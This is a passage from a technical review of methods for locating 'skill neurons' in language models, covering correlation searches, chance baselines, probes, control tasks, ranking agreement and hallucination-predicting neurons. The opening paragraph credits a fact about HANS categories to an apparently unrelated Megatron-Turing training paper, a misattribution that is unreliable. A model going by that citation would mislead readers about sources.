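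The label also doesn't separate examples with lexical overlap from examples without it, because all three categories contain it. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) explains that the categories are nested: every constituent case is a subsequence case, and every subsequence case is a lexical-overlap case. A neuron that detected lexical overlap perfectly would therefore be equally active on all three, and its correlation with the metric would be zero. The selected neurons must track something that differs between the groups, such as word order, sentence length or the wording of particular templates. And since the metric records which template an example came from, it doesn't show whether the model used the shortcut on that example.

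Choosing the neurons on some templates and testing them on others would at least rule out neurons that recognise a single template.

### How large a correlation chance can produce

As with predictivity, some neurons will score well by luck, and the number of comparisons is large even for a small model. The documentation of the software library PaddleNLP gives 24 layers for the first-generation Qwen-1.8B. Its configuration file lists a feed-forward width of 11,008, but the real width is 5,504, as hafezmg48, in *Intermediate_size is doubled in config.json*, pointed out on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The Qwen 1.5 version appears to have the same dimensions. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists 25 layers for it, apparently because it counts the word embeddings as one. This makes

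24 × 5,504 × 20 = 2,641,920

pairs of a neuron and a prompt position.

If M such pairs are independent of one another and unrelated to the metric, and the activations are roughly normally distributed, the largest correlation over N examples is approximately

r_max ≈ √(1 − M^(−2/(N − 2)))

The table gives the result for three values of M. The first value counts each Qwen neuron once, as if its 20 positions were copies of each other. The last is for Mistral-Large, which has 123 billion parameters, and is based on the dimensions in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) and the same 20 positions.

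| Pairs compared | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132,096 (Qwen, one position) | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 2,641,920 (Qwen, 20 positions) | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 50,462,720 (Mistral-Large, 20 positions) | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

The formula overstates the correlation by about 0.03 for 100 examples and 0.01 for 1,000. The size of the validation set matters much more than the size of the model, so it makes little difference that real neurons are not independent. Treating the 20 positions as one lowers the figure for 1,000 examples only from 0.17 to 0.15. However, a few very large activations could raise the chance level, because a single outlier can dominate a Pearson correlation.

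Zhao and colleagues don't report the size of their validation sets, which matters for interpreting the HANS result. With about 100 examples, chance would produce about ten neurons with correlations of 0.43 or more, but with 1,000 it would produce none. The correlation of 0.83 in the first experiment is unlikely to be due to chance, since that would require a validation set of only about 20 examples.

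One remedy is to shuffle the metric, so that each example gets the value of another, and repeat the whole search. The best score that results shows what luck can achieve with these particular activations, including their outliers and their correlations with each other. After B shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles whose best score is at least the real one) / (B + 1)

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes this formula for interpretability methods in general. With twenty shuffles, the p-value can fall just below 0.05, and with a hundred, just below 0.01. The activations don't change between shuffles, so the model has to process the examples only once.

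*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that, in a BERT model with random weights, some components of the activations correlated with sentiment over 300 film-review sentences at the usual 5% significance level. A standard correction for multiple comparisons should remove these correlations. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Some places in its brain appeared to respond because the researchers tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

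The other remedy is to hold out data, for example by choosing the neuron and prompt position on half of the examples and measuring the correlation on the other half, where only one comparison is left. With 1,000 held-out examples, an unrelated neuron's correlation will be between −0.06 and 0.06 about 95% of the time. Oikarinen and colleagues likewise recommend testing a verbal description of a neuron on different data from the data that suggested it.

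Neither remedy deals with differences in vocabulary or templates. A neuron that detects the word "where" would pass both tests, because its correlation with the spatial-reasoning label is real.

### A shortcut found through the loss

In the third experiment, Zhao and colleagues used multiple-choice arithmetic questions from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, and took the model's loss on each question as the metric. Nobody had sorted the questions by skill. The top ten neurons had correlations of at least 0.93, and again only a few neurons had correlations this high.

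They then read the ten questions on which the selected neuron was least active. All ten involved multiplication, and the last digit was enough to identify the right option in each. For example, 56,510 × 52,373 must end in 0 because 0 × 3 = 0, and 2,959,598,230 is the only option they print that does. The neuron's activations were clearly different between the questions with this shortcut and those without it.

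This is the most interesting of the three results, because the search found a category the researchers had not anticipated. The neuron distinguishes questions where the shortcut would work, but the model may not use the shortcut. In the printed example, the number of digits also identifies the right answer. The product of two numbers slightly above 50,000 is about 3 billion, which has ten digits, and the two wrong options shown have eight and twelve. To test which cue the model uses, one could replace the wrong options with numbers that have the right last digit, or with numbers of the right length, and see which change lowers its accuracy.

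More generally, loss depends on many things besides skill, including answer length. Suppose the model gives the first digit of the answer a probability of 1/2, then copies the rest of the chosen option without difficulty. Its loss on the first digit is −ln(1/2) = 0.69. If each digit is one token and the loss is averaged over tokens, as it is during prompt training, a two-digit answer has a loss of 0.35 and a ten-digit answer has a loss of 0.07, even though the model is equally unsure in both cases. Multiplying large numbers gives long answers, so a neuron that tracked only length could correlate strongly with the loss, and its extreme examples would be multiplication questions.

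A partial correlation removes the effect of length ℓ:

r(a,m | ℓ) = (r_am − r_aℓ·r_mℓ) / √[(1 − r_aℓ²)(1 − r_mℓ²)]

If activation and loss correlate at 0.93 and each correlates with length at a hypothetical 0.95, their partial correlation controlling for length is only 0.28. Zhao and colleagues don't report controlling for length.

Difficulty is another confound. A neuron may be more active whenever the model is uncertain, whatever the subject, and it would then correlate with the loss on arithmetic without being specific to arithmetic. Checking whether it also correlates with the loss on an unrelated task would reveal this.

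Here too, the formula as written takes the signed maximum, so it could miss a neuron that is active when the model can solve a question easily, because that neuron's activation correlates negatively with the loss. That may be why the shortcut showed up among the questions on which the selected neuron was least active.

Although Zhao and colleagues leave causality to future work, their abstract describes the neurons as ones that "drive known skills".

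### Reading the extreme examples

The last step of the method is to look for a pattern in the examples with the highest or lowest activations. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues had demonstrated a weakness of this step four years earlier, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They passed about 625,000 sentences from four collections of text through BERT and looked at the sentences with the highest activations. Their "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of the final hidden state, not feed-forward neurons.

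The apparent meaning of neuron 221 depended on which collection of text its top sentences came from. Those from Quora asked about the meaning of song titles, those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels were about people taking things such as a document or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket. The neurons examined showed an average of 2.5 different patterns each across the four collections.

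To find out how easily people see patterns, two annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained top-scoring or random sentences. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of top-scoring sentences for neurons and 14% of the random sets. They also both saw one in 82% of the top-scoring sets for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted sums of all the coordinates. So the patterns were real, but they were about as common for random directions as for neurons.

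Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar hidden states, so the most extreme sentences in any direction tend to resemble each other. The hidden states of each collection also occupy their own region, so the same direction leads to a different group of similar sentences in each. Some patterns do hold more widely. In the Quora questions, for example, "quick" became steadily rarer as one neuron's activation rose.

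The arithmetic neuron could be the same illusion, since its ten examples all come from one dataset. Comparing all questions with and without the shortcut helps guard against this, because it also covers questions in the middle of the range. Testing the neuron on multiplication questions from another source would be a stronger safeguard.

Extreme examples are also poor evidence of how broad a description should be. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active for dogs and cats. "Animal" fits the images that activate it as well as "pet" does, because every pet is an animal. To rule out "animal", one must also check images of other animals, such as bears and flamingos, which leave the neuron inactive. Similarly, "multiplication", "a long answer" and "the last digit is enough" may all fit the ten arithmetic questions. To choose between them, one needs questions that have one of these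 properties but not the others.

### Who decides what counts as a skill

People chose all the labels so far, from sentiment to lexical overlap. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) object in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* that a model may not divide its abilities the same way. A list of school subjects, for example, gives every model the same skills, even though two models may process the same material differently. They accept that human categories are useful for people, but argue that anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour should start from the distinctions in its own activations.

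They look for these distinctions without labels. For each worked solution to a maths problem, they combine the hidden states of all layers and average them over the tokens. They then use principal component analysis to find the directions along which the solutions differ most. GPT-5 reads the most extreme examples at both ends of each direction and describes each end. In Llama3-8B, the main direction runs from symbolic calculus to conceptual reasoning about discrete objects such as graphs. In Qwen2.5-3B, it runs from calculus to proofs about strategies in combinatorial games.

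The usual subjects only partly match these directions. Kang and colleagues plotted two directions, and number theory and calculus separated fairly well along one of them. No subject separated well along the other, which was the most prominent direction. If this is typical, correlating neurons with subject labels could miss the largest differences between a model's activations.

A large difference in activations need not reflect a skill. Some directions seem to reflect style or length, such as one in Llama that runs from short arithmetic answers to long rigorous proofs. The names given to directions may also be unreliable, because in BERT even random directions seemed meaningful when people read the sentences at their extremes.

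Kang and colleagues instead argue from practical usefulness. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,000 solutions chosen along one of its own directions, and the model then solved 60.75% of MATH-500 test problems, compared with 50% after training on random solutions. But training on a dataset built around human-defined skills gave 59%, so the advantage over human categories was small. The solutions in these two datasets also came from different sources, and Kang and colleagues had first run small training trials to find the most promising direction.

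They also shifted Llama's hidden states along its main direction while it solved problems. The share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 71% to 75.8%, and to 74.2% when they shifted the states the opposite way. If each end of the direction were a separate skill, one would expect the two shifts to differ more in their effects on accuracy.

A loss-based metric partly addresses the objection. It doesn't require anyone to list skills in advance, and it varies from model to model because different questions are hard for different models. In the arithmetic experiment, it revealed a division of the material that the researchers had not planned to look for.

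But people still choose the questions and decide what the extreme examples have in common. Computing the loss also requires an answer key. Zhao and colleagues describe the loss as the model's own confidence, but a model that is confident in a wrong answer has a high loss. The entropy of its predicted probabilities, which is low when one answer clearly dominates, would be closer to confidence and require no key. Neither measure identifies the skill involved. If the model is equally good at two skills, its loss is the same on both, so a neuron that distinguishes them may not correlate with the loss at all. Finding that neuron would require a label for one of the skills, or a method such as principal component analysis that compares the activations directly.

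## What classifier tests show about a neuron ranking

Different scores rank the same neurons differently, so researchers need a way to compare rankings. The most common method is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations of the top k neurons alone. Researchers then treat the probe's accuracy on new examples as a measure of the ranking's quality. Training the probe doesn't change the language model's weights.

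Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, applied this check to recurrent networks for translation and language modelling. As in the other neuron studies compared here, their "neurons" are coordinates of a hidden state, not feed-forward units. They first trained a probe on all the neurons of a translation model, and it tagged English words by part of speech with 93.5% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 69.8% when they set all but the top 10% of neurons to zero, and to 15.8% when they kept only the bottom 10%. They then trained new probes on the selected neurons only, which reached 89.1% with the top 10% and 80.6% with the bottom 10%.

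The first comparison exaggerates the difference because the ranking came from the probe's own weights. The probe gives the bottom neurons almost no weight, so it can't do well with them whatever information they hold. Retraining removes this problem and shrinks the gap from 54 points to 8.5. Even 89.1% is below the 91.6% accuracy achieved by giving each word its most frequent tag.

### Three ways of ranking neurons

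Dalvi and colleagues rank neurons by the weights of a linear probe. The probe's weights θ minimise

L(θ) = −Σᵢ log P_θ(lᵢ | xᵢ) + λ₁‖θ‖₁ + λ₂‖θ‖₂²

The first term is large when the probe gives the correct labels lᵢ a low probability. The other two terms penalise the sum of the absolute weights and the sum of the squared weights. Setting λ₂ = 0 gives the lasso method, and setting λ₁ = 0 gives the ridge method. The neuron with the largest absolute weight for a label ranks first for that label.

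Ridge and lasso differ in how they weight neurons that carry the same signal. Suppose neurons A and B have identical activations and the probe needs a total weight of 1 on them. Ridge penalizes squared weights, so putting all the weight on A gives a penalty of 1, while splitting it equally gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Ridge therefore splits the weight, and both neurons move down the ranking. Lasso penalizes absolute weights, which gives a penalty of 1 in either case, so it may arbitrarily keep one neuron and drop the other.

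Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, criticise weight-based rankings for this sensitivity to correlated neurons, and also because the weights depend on each neuron's variance and on the penalty. They instead fit a multivariate normal distribution to the hidden states h of all words with a given label v, and apply Bayes' rule:

p(v | h) = p(v) N(h | μᵥ, Σᵥ) / Σᵤ p(u) N(h | μᵤ, Σᵤ)

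Here μᵥ and Σᵥ are the mean and covariance for label v, and the sum in the denominator runs over all labels u. We can get a probe for a few neurons by deleting the other neurons' entries from the means and covariances. This makes it practical to build a ranking by repeatedly adding the neuron that most improves predictions on held-out data. If the probe had to be retrained for each candidate set, choosing 50 of BERT's 768 neurons this way would take about 38,400 training runs.

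Across 36 languages, about 35 BERT neurons were enough for most grammatical attributes, such as tense or number, and more neurons added little information. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also warn against interpreting accuracy without a baseline. Their probe averaged just over 65% accuracy on Latin, but always guessing the most common label also gave 65%.

The third method needs no probe. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, calculate the average activation q(z) for each label z and add up the differences between labels:

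r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|, summed over pairs of labels z and z′

In the film-review example, the neuron's average activation at the first prompt vector is 0.6 for favourable sentences and 0.3 for unfavourable ones, so its score is 0.3. At the second vector, its score is 0.7. Unlike predictivity or correlation, this score depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying all of a neuron's activations by ten would multiply its score by ten without making it any better at predicting the label.

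### Exchanging the rankings and the classifiers

Earlier studies tested each ranking with the probe that had produced it, so a high accuracy could mean that the ranking was good or that the probe was. To separate the two, Antverg and Belinkov tested every ranking with both the linear and the Gaussian probe. They used the three rankings in their original order and in reverse, plus a random ranking. The tests covered 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, drawn from nine languages, 13 grammatical attributes and three layers of multilingual BERT.

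In almost half of the combinations, every ranking beat the random one and the random one beat every reversed ranking, as one would hope. In the others, the choice of probe could matter more than the ranking. For Hindi parts of speech in layer 12, once the probes used enough neurons, the Gaussian probe was more accurate with a random or even a reversed ranking than the linear probe was with its own. For Russian animacy (whether a noun refers to something living) in layer 2, the linear probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the Gaussian probe did with its own, and the Gaussian probe was sometimes less accurate than always guessing the most common label. Few or none of the informative neurons there had normally distributed activations, so the Gaussian probe modelled them badly.

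Comparisons between rankings are more trustworthy when they use the same probe. Both probes were significantly more accurate with the original rankings than with the random one, and significantly less accurate with the reversed rankings than with the random one. This shows that all three methods tend to place informative neurons near the top.

The best ranking also depends on the number of neurons, k. The linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own when k was small, but worse when k was larger. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that the Gaussian method finds a few very informative neurons but then misses good combinations, because it adds neurons one at a time and never removes one it has already chosen.

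### What random neurons achieve

Fan and colleagues used one linear probe, trained without a penalty on its weights, to compare several neuron rankings. The table gives the probe's accuracy averaged over all parts of speech and all layers of BERT. Intersection over union (IoU) ranks neurons by the number of words that both activate the neuron and have the label, divided by the number that activate the neuron, have the label, or both.

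| Neurons | Ridge | Lasso | Difference of means | IoU | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 70 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

A classifier using 100 random neurons does as well as one using the top 30 neurons ranked by difference of means. The ridge method's lead over random neurons falls from 14 points with 30 neurons to 6 points with 100, so readers would learn little about the ranking from a study that reported only the 0.98 score.

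Fan and colleagues conclude that the probe can memorise the task whatever neurons it receives, and that the test favours rankings that come from similar probes. They turned to voting between methods instead. The second conclusion fits the table, in which both rankings based on linear probes do at least as well as the other two. But random neurons may do well for another reason. If many neurons carry information about parts of speech, a random hundred will include many of them, and a probe can reach 0.92 without memorising anything.

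### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They give every word in the vocabulary a random label and use that label wherever the word occurs. If "dog" happens to get the label "preposition", it is a preposition in every sentence. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and remembering its label. The selectivity of a probe is

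selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" measures a probe's selectivity, which is its accuracy on real labels minus its accuracy on random ones. On ELMo, a recurrent language model that predates BERT, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the second could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising words. Reducing its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

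Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because words are easier to identify there.

In the exchange experiment, the Gaussian probe was less selective than the linear one once there were enough neurons. Memorising words is particularly helpful for predicting parts of speech, since words such as pronouns and determiners nearly always have the same tag. This may explain why the Gaussian probe did so well on Hindi parts of speech even with a reversed ranking.

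However, low selectivity has more than one possible cause. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve the control task by returning the label a word had in the training data, or the most common label if the word is new. If 5% of the words in a test are new and the most common label covers 15% of cases, the table will be right about 1 − 0.05 × 0.85 ≈ 96% of the time. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when a randomly initialised model replaced the trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on how easily the activations identify a word, as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise.

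Selectivity is harder to interpret for small groups of neurons. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) reports it for probes trained on all neurons and for probes trained on selected ones. But a few neurons may not be able to distinguish thousands of words. Control accuracy would then fall, and selectivity could rise even if the neurons were poorly chosen. Testing random groups of the same size would show how much of the rise comes from size alone.

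Control tasks remain in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies one to part-of-speech tagging, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode a property. That claim is too strong for the tasks in which researchers look for skill neurons. Most film reviews occur only once, so a probe can't do well on new reviews by remembering old ones, and its accuracy on random labels would be at chance however many superficial cues it used. A better control would assign random labels to something that recurs, for example one label to each of the 30 sentence templates in HANS. A probe that predicted these labels as well as the real ones could be relying on the templates.

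### Checking the statistic itself

Scores such as correlation, IoU and the difference of means need no probe, but they can also be misleading. Oikarinen and colleagues tested measures with missing and extra labels. To pass, a measure had to drop for more than 90% of neurons, both real ones and simulated ones that match a concept perfectly. Only correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision–recall curve passed.

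To see why other measures fail, suppose 10 of 1,000 examples have a label, and a neuron's activation is 1 on those ten and 0 on the rest. With the correct labels, every measure in the table is 1. The first two columns of numbers give each measure's value after removing five of the ten labels and after adding ten false ones. The last two give the share of real neurons for which Oikarinen and colleagues found that the measure dropped.

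| Measure | Example, labels missing | Example, extra labels | Real neurons, labels missing | Real neurons, extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.995 | 0.99 | 24% | 70% |
| AUROC | 0.997 | 0.75 | 53% | over 99% |
| Difference of means | 0.995 | 0.50 | 60% | 99% |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 94% | over 99% |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.70 | 99% | over 99% |

The AUROC here measures how well a neuron's activation predicts the label, as in skill-neuron studies. The version that does poorly with extra labels instead measures how well the label predicts whether the neuron is active.

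The missing-labels column also illustrates a common problem in ranking neurons. Suppose only five examples have the label, and a neuron is active on those five and five others. Its difference of means is 0.995, so it ranks just behind a neuron that detects the label perfectly, even though half the examples it is active on lack the label. The problem is smaller for common labels. If 250 examples had the label and a neuron were active on those and 250 others, its difference of means would be 0.67.

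A measure can also be inaccurate because the sample is small. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive limits on this error. They consider one neuron and search many concepts for the best match, but the same argument works for one label and many neurons. If there are M candidates and n independently drawn examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's measured accuracy is within

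r = √( ln(2M/δ) / 2n )

of its true value. For the AUROC, one divides r by √(ρ(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the share of examples with the label.

For the 2022 search for film-review neurons, M is 36,864 × 127, the number of pairs of a neuron and a prompt vector, and n is 13,470. With δ = 0.05, r is 0.027, close to the estimated two points added by luck. With the same number of examples, r would be ten times as large, 0.27, for the AUROC of a label that only 1% of examples have.

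Accuracy had the smallest sampling error in Yan and colleagues' simulations, even for a concept present in only one example in 1,000. But it failed both label tests, so a precise estimate of accuracy may still be a poor measure of how well a neuron matches a rare concept. They use "faithfulness" to mean a high true similarity between a neuron's activation and a concept, which is a claim about prediction, not about how the model uses the neuron. Their experiments use synthetic data and image models, but the formula doesn't depend on the type of model.

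### Encoded and used information

A probe shows that activations contain information about a label, but later layers may ignore that information. Antverg and Belinkov tested this by changing the top-ranked neurons and observing which word the model then produced. For a word with label z, they moved the selected activations towards the average for another label z′:

h ← h + α(q(z′) − q(z))

The factor α fell from 8 for the top-ranked neuron to 0 for the lowest-ranked one. The measure was how often the output became the same word with a different attribute, such as "made" instead of "makes".

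In the last layer of multilingual BERT, tested on Spanish singular and plural, this happened for 40% of predictions with 80 neurons chosen by difference of means. The linear ranking reached 23% with 150 neurons, and the Gaussian ranking reached 16% with 140. The order was similar in most other cases, although the difference of means had usually come last in the probe tests. All three rankings changed outputs more effectively than random ones, and reversed rankings had no effect. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses, but the two are not the same.

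The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison favors the difference-of-means method. The intervention moves each neuron in proportion to q(z′) − q(z), and the method ranks neurons by the same difference, so it selects the neurons that the intervention changes most. This may also have helped the linear ranking, whose top neurons overlapped more with those of the difference-of-means ranking than the Gaussian ranking's did. In a second model, XLM-R, the linear and difference-of-means rankings did about equally well. Moving each selected neuron by the same number of standard deviations would be a fairer test.

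Of the five claims about a skill neuron, a probe can directly support only the claim about prediction. The evidence is good if every ranking is tested with the same probe on new examples, and the selected neurons predict clearly better than random neurons from the same layers. High accuracy also shows that the selected neurons, as a group, are sufficient for the probe to make its predictions, but the probe learns its own way of combining their activations, which may differ from the model's.

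A probe can provide evidence that a group of neurons isn't unique, but it can't establish that one is. If a probe trained on all the other neurons is just as accurate, the information is also available outside the group, as Donnelly and Roegiest found when they removed the sentiment unit. Probe accuracy doesn't show which neurons the model uses, because a probe would also be perfectly accurate on the toy network's idle neuron B.

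## Agreement between methods and stability across samples

A probe can be accurate even when it is trained on random neurons, so researchers also check neuron rankings without probes. They compare the neurons that different methods select, or run one method on different samples of examples and see whether it selects the same neurons.

The usual measure for both is the Jaccard overlap of two sets of neurons, A and B:

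J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard overlap of two sets of neurons is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. The IoU score uses the same formula to compare a neuron with a label. If two lists of ten neurons have five in common, their Jaccard overlap is 5/15 = 0.33. In general, two sets of equal size that share a fraction p of their neurons have J = p/(2 − p). Some papers report p as the overlap, which gives higher numbers.

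Two random sets of k neurons out of N have a Jaccard overlap of about k/(2N − k). For 50 of the 768 coordinates in one of BERT's hidden states, that is 0.03. For 10 of the 348,160 feed-forward neurons in Gemma 3 4B, it is about 0.00001. Almost any overlap between short lists from a large model is therefore far above chance.

### Letting the methods vote

Fan and colleagues distrusted probe accuracy and had no answer key, so they borrowed an idea from voting theory. Their hypothesis is that neurons selected by several different methods carry more information about a concept than neurons selected by only one. They score a method by how well its top s neurons, Sₘ, agree with the choices of the other methods. With M methods in total, the first score is

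AvgOverlap(m) = (1/(M − 1)) Σⱼ J(Sₘ, Sⱼ), summed over all methods j other than m

The second score, NeuronVote, also accounts for the order of the neurons. For each of the other methods, the top-ranked neuron gets s points, the second gets s − 1, and so on. The s neurons with the most points form a joint list, and NeuronVote is the Jaccard overlap between that list and Sₘ.

Suppose four methods each name their top three neurons:

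| Method | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| Q | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| R | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| S | 7 | 4 | 8 |

P and Q share neurons 4 and 9 and contain four distinct neurons in total, so their overlap is 2/4 = 0.5. The overlap of P and R is also 0.5, and that of P and S is 1/5 = 0.2. P's AvgOverlap is the mean of these, 0.4. To compute P's NeuronVote, we add up the points from Q, R and S. Neuron 4 gets 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 points, neuron 9 gets 5, neuron 7 gets 4, and neurons 5 and 8 get 1 each. The top three, neurons 4, 9 and 7, form the joint list. P shares two neurons with this list, and together they contain four distinct neurons, so P's NeuronVote is 2/4 = 0.5.

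Fan and colleagues compared six methods for finding part-of-speech neurons in BERT. The table shows averages over layers 1, 6 and 12 and over lists of 10, 30 and 50 neurons. Probeless is their name for the difference of means, and the elastic net is a linear probe with ridge and lasso penalties.

| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Elastic net | 0.258 | 0.514 |
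| Lasso | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Ridge | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random | 0.021 | 0.021 |

The random score matches the chance formula, and all six methods score well above it. Fan and colleagues conclude that Probeless is the most consistent method. They also write that the methods share over 60% of their top neurons, but this is true only of the closest pairs, such as Probeless and the elastic net in layer 1 (66%). Even Probeless has an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.27 with the other methods, equivalent to sharing about 42% of their top neurons.

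### Shared errors

Agreement between methods is only informative if the methods can make different mistakes. Suppose we add two exact copies of method S to the panel in the example. S's AvgOverlap rises from 0.30 to 0.58 because S agrees perfectly with its copies, while P's falls from 0.40 to 0.32. S then scores higher than P, even though the copies add no information about the neurons.

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods can form a "lobby", and three of their six methods are linear probes that differ only in the penalty. They tested how much this matters by varying which methods voted. The elastic net beat Probeless with three of the 15 panels of voters, and those three all included the lasso. With the lasso as the only voter, the elastic net had a NeuronVote of 0.516 and Probeless had 0.449. Probeless won with the other 12 panels, including all seven without the lasso.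 So the lasso and the elastic net do favour each other, but this doesn't explain why Probeless came first.

Agreement with similar methods could also raise Probeless's score. As a demonstration, Fan and colleagues invented a method called MeanSelect, which divides the difference of means by the range of the neuron's activations. It scored 0.476 in layer 6 of BERT, and its high scores gave them confidence in it. But the method it agreed with most was Probeless, which uses nearly the same formula.

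A more diverse panel would not remove errors that come from the data, because all six methods use the same activations and labels. A neuron that only detects the word "where" could get a vote from every method as a spatial-reasoning neuron, and the toy network's idle neuron B would be as likely to get votes as neuron A.

Two methods can also produce very different lists of neurons and both be right about which ones are informative. Once the Gaussian method has selected a neuron, adding a copy of it gains little, while ridge spreads its weight over all the copies. Fan and colleagues consider it more a theoretical than a practical possibility that a good method would find an entirely different set of neurons, but the redundancy in real models makes at least a partly different set quite likely.

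### Neurons that predict hallucinations

Stability matters most when researchers claim to have found the particular neurons behind a behaviour. A recent example concerns hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a language model. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's feed-forward neurons can reliably predict them. They found these neurons in five steps:

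1. Ask the model each general-knowledge question from the dataset TriviaQA ten times, sampling its answers at random. Keep 1,000 questions that it always answers correctly and 1,000 that it always answers wrongly. Refusals such as "I don't know" don't count as wrong answers.
2. Have GPT-4o mark the tokens that contain the answer itself.
3. Measure each neuron's contribution to its layer's output at every token. If hₜ is the output of the feed-forward layer at token t, and hₜ⁽ʲ⁾ is the part that neuron j adds, the contribution is ‖hₜ⁽ʲ⁾‖/‖hₜ‖. Average it over the answer tokens, and separately over all other tokens.
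4. Train a logistic regression classifier with a lasso (L1) penalty to distinguish the answer tokens of false responses from the answer tokens of true responses and from all non-answer tokens.
5. Call the neurons with positive weights H-neurons.

Step 4 uses non-answer tokens to exclude neurons that are active all the time, and true answers to exclude neurons that are active whenever the model states a fact.

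In six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, the H-neurons made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of all neurons. Classifiers that used only these neurons detected hallucinations on TriviaQA with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. They also worked on biomedical questions, with 66% to 76% accuracy, although Gao and colleagues had trained them only on TriviaQA. On questions about things that don't exist, five of the six beat the classifiers that used random neurons, but the one for Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.1%, against 50.6%. Multiplying the H-neurons' activations by up to three generally made the models more likely to accept false premises and follow harmful instructions, so Gao and colleagues suggest that the neurons encode a tendency to comply at the expense of truth.

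The number of neurons is small partly because of the lasso penalty, since a stronger penalty leaves fewer neurons. Gao and colleagues chose the penalty strength that gave the best combination of classifier accuracy and performance on TriviaQA with the H-neurons suppressed. Their result shows that a few dozen neurons are enough to predict hallucinations fairly well in a model like Gemma 3 4B, but other neurons may carry the same signal.

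### Why the lasso chooses arbitrarily

The lasso's choice between two neurons can be arbitrary even if they are only similar, and a simplified case shows how small a difference can decide the choice. Suppose a linear regression predicts the label from two neurons, with all variables scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The neurons have correlations c₁ and c₂ with the label, where c₁ > c₂, and correlation ρ with each other. The regression minimises half the mean squared error plus λ(|w₁| + |w₂|), where w₁ and w₂ are the neurons' weights.

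With only the first neuron in use, the best weight is w₁ = c₁ − λ. Giving the second neuron a small positive weight would reduce the error at a rate of c₂ − ρw₁ and increase the penalty at a rate of λ. It is therefore not worthwhile if c₂ − ρ(c₁ − λ) ≤ λ, which we can rearrange to

c₁ − c₂ ≥ (1 − ρ)(c₁ − λ)

For example, let ρ = 0.95, c₁ = 0.50 and λ = 0.40. The right-hand side is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so the lasso drops the second neuron if its correlation with the label is 0.495 or less. If that correlation is 0.49, the lasso weights are 0.10 and 0. A ridge penalty of the same strength, (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²), would give 0.22 and 0.20.

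With 1,000 examples, two such neurons that are in fact equally good predictors typically differ by nearly 0.01 by chance alone. The lasso will therefore often keep the first neuron in one sample and the second in another. This changes the list of selected neurons but hardly affects the predictions, because the two neurons are nearly interchangeable. Zou and Hastie pointed out this behaviour in 2005 and proposed the elastic net to remedy it.

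This may also explain why NeuronVote fell more for the elastic net and the lasso than for Probeless between layers 6 and 12 of BERT. The elastic net's score fell from 0.544 to 0.391 and the lasso's from 0.545 to 0.395, while Probeless dropped only from 0.550 to 0.515. Fan and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the last layer to the strong correlations between its neurons.

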